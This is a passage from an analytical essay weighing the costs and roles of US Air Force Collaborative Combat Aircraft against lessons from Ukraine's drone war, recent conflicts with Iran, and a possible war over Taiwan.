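The Low-Cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, is an American one-way attack drone that the Arizona company SpektreWorks copied from wrecked Shaheds recovered by Ukrainian troops. Defense One's *Ukraine is helping the US catch up with modern warfare* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has deployed a squadron of them. A Pentagon poster for LUCAS quoted President Trump talking about a drone for $35,000 to $40,000. At $40,000 per drone, even if only one in fifty reached its target, each hit would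 cost $2 million.

LUCAS also had trouble in testing. A foreign intelligence official told Defense One that several had veered off course, blown up on launch or failed to launch. Central Command would not confirm this and said such reports were not typical of the wider effort. One of its officials defended crashes as what "fail fast and cheap" looks like. Testers can accept crashes much more easily with a $40,000 drone than with a $27.5 million one. But LUCAS is an alternative to cruise missiles and bombs, and nobody has proposed it for shooting down fighters.

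The aviation writer Bill Sweetman criticizes the CCA more directly in The Strategist's *The big question over fighter-like drones* (2025). He starts from logistics and does not draw on Ukraine. The first CCAs are about the size of the Folland Gnat, a small British jet fighter of the 1950s, and like any fighter they need runways, fuel, parking and maintenance. They lack the range to deploy from the United States once a war starts in the western Pacific, so the Air Force would have to keep them at forward bases and protect them there.

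Sweetman cites a Mitchell Institute exercise in which the teams playing the American side asked for far more expendable aircraft than recoverable ones. Expendable aircraft can be smaller because they need no fuel for the trip home, and like ammunition they need little upkeep. If they don't use runways, they can also launch from places the enemy has not thought to attack.

His example of an expendable aircraft is StormShroud, a propeller-driven British drone that carries a radar jammer and takes off from a portable catapult. A group of them would fly toward an enemy radar just ahead of the main attack. The mission would succeed if the attacking aircraft got through unharmed, even if the defenders shot down every drone. Cost per kill cannot measure that success because the drones kill nothing, so the relevant comparison is with the price of the crewed aircraft they save.

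The Air Force is also buying expendable weapons, but to supplement CCAs. DefenseScoop reported in September 2026 that the service's budget documents show plans for nearly 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years to overwhelm enemy air defenses. The Air Force also wants 500 new drones by 2032 to replace the MQ-9 Reaper, an older surveillance and strike drone that has reportedly suffered considerable losses in the war with Iran. The competition for the replacement implied a price below $30 million, according to Breaking Defense.

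### What a low price leaves out

The main objection to Sweetman's argument, which he partly concedes, is that a much smaller aircraft carries less and flies less far, and Air Force planners regard range as critical. A drone that has to launch close to the enemy loses some of the advantage of not needing a runway, because more weapons can reach its launch crews.

Another objection is that a cheap reusable aircraft may be built to last longer than it survives. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Futures Boss Leans Toward ‘Low End’ CCA in Next Increment*, an unnamed industry critic asked why anyone would build an aircraft to last hundreds of hours and then use it like a missile. The critic has a point if losses are high. An aircraft with a one-in-four chance of being shot down on each sortie flies four sorties on average, so an engine and landing gear built for hundreds of hours are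 mostly wasted on it.

The opposite worry is that the Air Force will save money on the wrong things, such as stealth. An industry official discussing Vectis, a stealthy drone that Lockheed Martin hopes to sell as a CCA, told Tirpak (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus*, that without some stealth, CCAs would be "expensive cannon fodder". Lockheed has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it follows from the formula if stealth lowers the loss rate enough. However, stealth does not protect aircraft parked on a runway. In CSIS's wargames of a conflict with China, the enemy destroyed the vast majority of aircraft on the ground, F-35s as readily as CCAs. Gregory Allen of CSIS concluded that the Air Force needs more aircraft rather than better ones.

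Allen and his coauthor Isaac Goldston also question the assumption, made in most discussion of CCA costs, that the Air Force must give up performance or service life to save money. They point to SpaceX, which undercut its established rival in launching government satellites without a loss of quality, partly by using ordinary commercial chips with backups instead of the radiation-hardened ones others had bought. If competition lowered the price of a CCA in the same way, the loss rate would not have to rise.

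The purchase price is only part of what a fleet costs. In *CCA Sticker Shock*, Sharp (2025) objects that officials and journalists talk almost entirely about the price of each airframe, leaving out research, software, and the people and parts needed to keep a fleet flying. His team at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments surveyed experts in government and industry and used their answers to model six scenarios. Through 2045, a fleet of $9 million CCAs would cost $35 billion to $55 billion, while a fleet of $37 million CCAs would cost $80 billion to $125 billion. Cutting the price of the aircraft by about three-quarters therefore cuts the total by only a little over half.

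This weakens the case for price caps like the House committee's, but it can also count against CCAs. The operating cost in the formula above covers only a wartime flight, not the years of upkeep before it. Suppose each aircraft also costs $1 million a year to keep ready through ten years of peace. If the enemy shoots it down on one sortie in ten, it makes ten sorties on average, and the extra $10 million adds $1 million to each kill. At one loss in four sorties, it adds $2.5 million. Upkeep therefore favors an aircraft that survives, or a weapon that can be stored in a box, over a cheap CCA that needs a fighter's maintenance and is soon shot down.

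The Air Force hopes to make the CCA more like the weapon in a box. Officials told Tirpak that most training would take place in simulators and that CCAs could stay in their crates until needed. But the maintenance plan is at an early stage, and the system that would carry it out is already stretched. Harper reports that the Air Force is $14 billion short on spare parts funding and that its maintenance depots have about 2,600 vacancies. Sharp still supports the program. Even by his estimates, CCAs would take less than 5 percent of Air Force spending over ten years and cost less over their lifetimes than many crewed aircraft. He fears that Congress will punish the program if the full cost comes as a surprise.

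### Is Increment 2 getting cheaper?

Air Force leaders have differed over how capable and expensive the second batch should be. As he left office in early 2025, Kendall thought a price 20 or 30 percent above Increment 1 would be reasonable for a more capable aircraft. The War Zone's *Air Force's Next Batch Of Collaborative Combat Drones Could Be Less 'Exquisite'* puts that at roughly $25 million to $36 million. By April, Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, who led the service's future force planning, expected something "closer to this low-end thing". Kendall's successor, Troy Meink, went further and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would like Increment 2 to cost "maybe half" of $30 million. Industry officials replied that $15 million would buy something more like a reusable cruise missile than a stealthy wingman.

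The program has not committed to Meink's preference. In March 2026 Helfrich said that the Air Force would choose whichever concepts gave "the best return on investment", whether that meant many cheap aircraft or fewer costly ones. The engine contracts leave both possibilities open. Four teams are designing small engines with 1,400 to 1,600 pounds of thrust, and two companies are working on engines with 5,000 to 6,000 pounds. According to DefenseScoop, John Sneden, who runs the propulsion work, told reporters in July that he expected Increment 2's requirements to be "greater", so he was not simply taking engines off the shelf. His comment suggests that the program is not planning to halve the price.

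The reasons officials give for buying cheaper aircraft mostly concern how many they can field and where they can launch them. Kunkel wanted enough aircraft to confuse an enemy from several directions at once, and was interested in launching them without airfields. He came closest to the lesson many people draw from Ukraine when he said that firing multimillion-dollar missiles at drones worth thousands "doesn't make sense for us". But he was arguing for cheaper weapons rather than cheaper aircraft, and the magazine's account of his remarks does not mention Ukraine.

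## Would Ukraine's lessons hold in a war with China?

Russia invaded Ukraine across a land border, and drone crews can reach the front by truck. To invade Taiwan, China would have to cross about 100 miles of sea, and American forces defending the island would have to travel much farther. Analysts have argued since 2022 about how much of what they learned from the air war over Ukraine would apply to such a war.

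### The case for air denial

Russia started the war with one of the world's largest air forces but never won control of the sky. Maximilian Bremer, then an Air Force colonel, and Kelly Grieco, a security scholar now at the Stimson Center think tank, give much of the credit to Ukraine's mobile air defenses in *In Denial About Denial* (2022). Ukrainian crews would fire a missile, switch off their radar and drive away before the Russians could find them. Eleven weeks into the war, photographs and videos confirmed the loss of only 24 of Ukraine's 250 S-300 launchers, although Ukraine was careful about what it revealed. Russian pilots who flew low to avoid radar came within range of guns and shoulder-fired missiles.

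Bremer and Grieco call this air denial, which means preventing an enemy from controlling the air even if you don't control it yourself. They borrow the idea from Julian Corbett, a British naval theorist who argued that a weaker fleet could hamper a stronger one just by surviving and remaining a threat.

Bremer and Grieco think the United States could deny China control of the air, as Ukraine has denied it to Russia. Washington wants to preserve the status quo, so China would have to attack, and it would struggle to land an army on Taiwan without controlling the air above it. Denying China that control should be cheaper for the United States than gaining control itself. *US Air Force needs to embrace air denial as a core mission* (Defense News, 2022) describes the force they want. Mobile missile launchers would threaten aircraft at high altitude, and anything flying lower would enter an "aerial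 minefield" of drones, guns, jammers and shoulder-fired missiles. The Air Force would shift from high-end fighters and bombers toward thousands of small, cheap drones.

Bremer and Grieco have become more critical of drones that accompany fighters. In 2022 they treated Frank Kendall's plan for such drones as a start, but wanted uncrewed aircraft to do more than serve as "loyal wingmen". In *In Defense of Denial* (Bremer and Grieco 2023), they wrote that drones sent with crewed jets into Chinese-defended airspace "will not be 'attritable'". In *Contesting the Air Littoral* (Grieco and Bremer 2024), they quoted a Mitchell Institute argument for CCAs as an example of old thinking, in which the Air Force tries to win at high altitude and neglects the airspace near the ground. In *The Future of Airpower Is Denial* (Grieco and Bremer 2025), they put the CCA's price at about $36 million, at least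 $6 million above Kendall's estimate for the first batch, and warned that such costs would limit how many aircraft the Air Force could buy.

### Caitlin Lee's reply

In *Winning the Air Battle for Taiwan*, Lee (2023) rejects air denial as a mission for the US Air Force. At the time, she ran the drone research center at the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to an association that campaigns for the service. She points out that denial did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, occupying territory and bombing cities.

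The invasion is weak evidence against denial as a deterrent, because Russia expected a quick victory and Ukraine's defenses had not yet proved effective. The years after it are better evidence for Lee's argument, because Russia has kept fighting without controlling the air. *In a State of Denial* (2023), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, adds that a war of attrition under mutual denial probably favors Russia.

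Russia can supply its army in Ukraine by road and rail, but a Chinese army on Taiwan would depend on ships and aircraft. Bremer and Grieco cite a finding that only 14 percent of modern amphibious operations succeeded when the attacker lacked air superiority. That figure may exaggerate the importance of air superiority, because an attacker without it is often weaker in other ways too. Their main historical example is the Battle of Britain in 1940, when Hitler postponed an invasion after failing to destroy Britain's fighter force. The battle supports a strategy of denying an attacker air superiority, but not the switch to cheap drones, since Britain relied on some of the best fighters of the time.

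Lee's larger objection is that American forces have to project power over long distances. She favors a "blunt and hold" strategy, in which American forces would sink the invasion fleet before Chinese troops could establish themselves on Taiwan. That could mean hitting tens of thousands of targets at short notice, and it requires at least brief control of the air inside China's defenses. Bremer and Grieco reply that the United States cannot count on winning that control. Trying would create pressure to bomb mainland China, which could start a nuclear war, so China might not believe an American threat to try.

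Lee concedes that air superiority would be difficult to gain, and does not show how the Air Force would do it. Bremer and Grieco have a different problem, because American forces would not be fighting on their own territory. They quote a Ukrainian air force spokesman who explained his side's success by saying "we operate on our own land". Missile launchers and short-range drones would have to be on Taiwan or nearby islands before the fighting began. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that Washington consider storing drones on Taiwan. It warns that this would be politically sensitive, but that delivering them after a war started would be very risky. Lee accepts that denial might suit Taiwan's own forces.

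The two sides also disagree about what drones have done in Ukraine. Lee wrote that "quadcopter dogfights" would not decide America's next war, and Bremer and Grieco answered that ground-based missiles had always been the foundation of their plan. But Lee is right that small drones were not regularly shooting down Russian aircraft. The evidence for the drones in the "aerial minefield" is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the missiles.

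Lee wants drones with the range to reach the fight, sensors to find ships, and weapons to attack them. They would also need more autonomy than Ukraine's drones, and would rely on stealth or numbers to survive. She does not mention CCAs by name, but her description resembles them. She also wants some drones that can operate without a conventional runway.

Grieco and Bremer's 2025 plan moves somewhat closer to her position. The United States would first use denial to wear down Chinese forces, then use crewed fighters and bombers to exploit brief openings, and seek lasting control only later. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Superiority Is More Than Denial*, Lt. Col. Ryan Stillwell still rejects denial, arguing that China would be adopting it if it worked. But China has built a huge arsenal of missiles that can keep American aircraft at a distance, which is a form of denial.

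Recent wars in Iran have given both sides new evidence. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* notes that Israel won air superiority over Iran in less than four days, even though its nearest air base was nearly 1,000 miles away. Stalemate in the air is therefore not inevitable, although China's defenses are far stronger than Iran's were. In the 2026 war, the United States controlled much of the sky above 20,000 feet, but Iran used cheap drones and missiles to keep the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed. Bremer and Grieco focus on this result in *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The case is evidence that denial can work for a country defending its own coast beside a 21-mile strait, a position closer to Taiwan's than to that of American forces flying in from elsewhere.

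### Why small drones matter so much in Ukraine

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British think tank RUSI, goes further than Lee and asks why small drones became so important. His *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), describes a front of more than 600 miles that both armies hold with few soldiers. Each army lost much of its armor and many of its best units early in the war, and neither has managed large-scale maneuver since mid-2023. Artillery ammunition is scarce, and small groups of infantry now cross minefields to attack fixed positions. Under these conditions, a cheap drone that can hit anything moving within 6 to 12 miles of the front is very useful.

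Even there, Bronk doubts that drones explain Russia's advances in 2024 and 2025. He gives more weight to glide bombs, which have wings that carry them a long way after release. Russian Su-34 jets drop hundreds a week from more than 40 miles behind the front. The bombs weigh 500 to 3,000 kilograms and can destroy fortified positions that protect soldiers from small drones. Ukraine has no effective way to intercept the jets. This also weakens the argument for air denial, because Ukraine's defenses keep Russian pilots from flying freely over the country but do not stop them from bombing its front line.

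### The distances in the Pacific

Bronk expects a war with China to be fought mostly in the air and at sea, with ground fighting limited to islands such as Taiwan. The table compares the reach of several aircraft with the distances involved. The figures for the quadcopter, the TB2 and the minimum Pacific distance come from Lee, and those for the FPV drone and American fighters come from Bronk. The Shahed's range comes from *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, an article from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC).

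| Aircraft or distance | Reach |
|---|---|
| DJI quadcopter | 46 minutes of flight |
| FPV drone with fiber-optic cable | About 15 miles |
| Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone | About 115 miles |
| F-22, F-35 and F/A-18E/F fighters | 350–600 miles out, then back |
| CCA, Increment 1 | More than 700 miles out, then back |
| Lee's minimum for a drone in the Pacific | About 1,150 miles |
| Guam to Taiwan | About 1,700 miles |
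| Shahed one-way attack drone | Up to about 1,840 miles, one way |

Small drones don't have nearly enough range. The TB2 can stay in the air for about a day, so its radio link limits its reach, not its fuel. The Shahed could reach Taiwan from Guam, but at about 185 kilometers per hour the flight would take 15 hours. A ship moving at 15 knots could cross the Taiwan Strait in six hours. A drone that slow could attack an airfield, but it could hit a moving ship only if someone kept updating its course.

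Lee does not say whether her minimum distance is one-way or covers the whole flight. An Increment 1 CCA can fly at least 1,400 miles in total, which meets her minimum only if she means the whole flight. It could fly to Taiwan and back from Okinawa, which is about 400 miles away, but not from Guam without refueling.

Longer range also makes drones more expensive. CNAS and CIMSEC both expect drones for the Pacific to cost more than those in Ukraine, and CNAS thinks CCAs will probably need to be even more sophisticated. But CNAS also wants large numbers of "good enough" long-range drones, including simple autonomous ones to attack Chinese ships, so the distance is not a reason to avoid buying in bulk.

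### Would CCAs change the balance?

China has thousands of advanced missiles that it could fire at American bases, aircraft carriers and refueling tankers. Bronk argues that small drones cannot stop these missiles or catch fighters flying high and fast. The United States would still need costly interceptors such as the Patriot and large stocks of air-to-air missiles. He notes that China, which has the world's largest drone industry, puts its main military effort into crewed aircraft, warships and missiles. Its air force is on course to have around 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. Small drones could help Taiwan's army defend its beaches, but would be of little use to American forces flying from Guam.

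Bronk would put the money into long-range missiles, crewed fighters, B-21 bombers and attack submarines rather than CCAs. He allows that CCAs may bring significant benefits, but the stealthy versions, at $20 million to $30 million each, would be too expensive to lose regularly in large numbers. CCAs also need people to maintain, arm, protect and move them, and those people would have to leave other work. He expects that CCAs will not "fundamentally change" the American position, because China is developing similar aircraft.

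Bronk's last objection to CCAs is his weakest. China is building stealth fighters too, and he treats that as a reason to buy more American ones. If both countries field CCAs, neither might gain an advantage, but a country without them could still fall behind. His points about cost and personnel are stronger because they concern whether the same money would buy more combat power elsewhere.

Other research is more hopeful about the value of large numbers of drones. Drawing on work at the research organization RAND, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large quantities of cheap, adaptable drones could help defeat a major power with larger forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force found in its own wargames that many low-end CCAs would be more valuable in a Pacific fight than a few advanced ones. That result is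 more relevant to the program than the number of FPV drones Ukraine uses, because the wargames concerned CCAs in the Pacific.

### Aircraft on the ground

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in an operation called Spider's Web. Its agents had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks. Drivers parked the trucks near the bases, the cabin roofs opened, and operators in Ukraine flew the drones at the aircraft on the ground. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

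The trucks carried the drones within range of their targets. The Vandenberg Coalition's *Drone Primer* (2026) concludes from the raid that drones let a few special forces troops behind enemy lines do much more damage. A year before the raid, Gen. James Slife, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, had already likened small drones to Lewes bombs, the explosives that British commandos planted on parked German aircraft in the Second World War.

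China could attack many American bases with land-based missiles, without smuggling anything. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Critical to Maintaining Military Balance with China*, the analyst Robert Haddick says China has more than 1,800 such missiles that can reach targets across the region. He says 30 to 50 hits on a major base are enough to suppress flights from it. If every missile got through, 1,800 could suppress flights from 36 to 60 bases once. Defenses would stop some missiles and crews would repair runways, but the United States has few major bases near Taiwan.

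Iran has shown that a much weaker country can do this kind of damage. In March 2026 its drones and missiles destroyed an E-3, a flying radar and command post, at a Saudi air base and damaged several refueling tankers. The Air Force had only 16 E-3s. *Iran's Asymmetric Counterair Campaign* (Bremer and Grieco, 2026) argues that the Air Force should automate such support aircraft before it automates high-end combat. It also warns that spreading aircraft over more bases takes years of preparation and the consent of allies, who may hesitate after seeing what happened to the Gulf states.

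The first CCAs need runways, so they would be exposed to the same attacks as fighters. A drone costing a few hundred dollars could wreck a parked CCA. A fleet of 500 could absorb losses that would cripple a fleet of 16, and crews could keep some CCAs in shelters or crates until they were needed. But the surviving CCAs would still depend on crewed fighters to assign their tasks and authorize attacks. Sweetman favors expendable drones that launch without runways, which avoid much of this problem.

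### Learning faster than the enemy

Kathleen McInnis and Ollie Shepers argue that focusing so much on types of drone is a mistake, because Ukraine's real advantage is how quickly it adapts (*Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine’s drone war*, Breaking Defense, August 2026). Soldiers report problems directly to manufacturers, who change the design and send the new version to the front within days or weeks. McInnis and Shepers run a company that brings Ukrainian technology to American buyers, but if they are right, the Pentagon has little reason to think that buying drones will be enough.

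The CCA program fits this advice in one respect, because the Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a set of briefing slides, lists "rapid" iteration and freedom from dependence on one supplier among the benefits. If a company's software performed badly against a new Chinese tactic, the Air Force could replace it without redesigning the aircraft.

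However, new software cannot add an antenna, a larger fuel tank or a better sensor. Some of Ukraine's most important changes were physical, including the fiber-optic cable. Ukrainian manufacturers also learn from thousands of combat flights a day, whereas CCA developers have only tests and simulations. And the Air Force still has to approve each change. Thomas, Atkins and Dyrud (2025) argue in *Print, Crash, and Reprint* that the service could adapt small drones within a day, but that its cautious rules on buying and flying them slow it down.

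Adapting quickly, as Ukraine has, would also have limits in a war with China. CNAS calls Ukraine "a cautionary tale" because it repeatedly found new ways to use drones, but Russia copied them and produced more. China could do the same with its larger drone industry. Adapting over several weeks would help in a long war, but some American planners want to sink an invasion fleet within 72 hours, which would leave little time to adapt.

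### CCAs in Europe

Conditions in Europe are closer to those in Ukraine. An Increment 1 CCA's combat radius is roughly the distance from Warsaw to Moscow, and NATO would be fighting on or near its own territory. Lt. Gen. Jason Hinds, who suggested using CCAs in Europe to defend against one-way attack drones, told reporters that they could also shoot down cruise missiles, according to Harper. He also described an offensive role, in which CCAs would help destroy an invader's air defenses and perhaps attack its troops. Hinds said that some allies wanted aircraft for both the defensive and offensive roles, and he expected experiments fairly soon.

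The defensive role is a direct response to the drone war, but using a CCA would not by itself fix the cost problem Hinds described. If it fired the same missile as a fighter, it would save money only on the flight. The offensive role draws less on the war in Ukraine, where neither side has been able to suppress the other's air defenses. If NATO could suppress Russia's, its aircraft could attack Russian forces before the front settled into the kind of stalemate that made small drones so valuable. But its CCAs would first have to survive on runways within range of Russian missiles and Shaheds.
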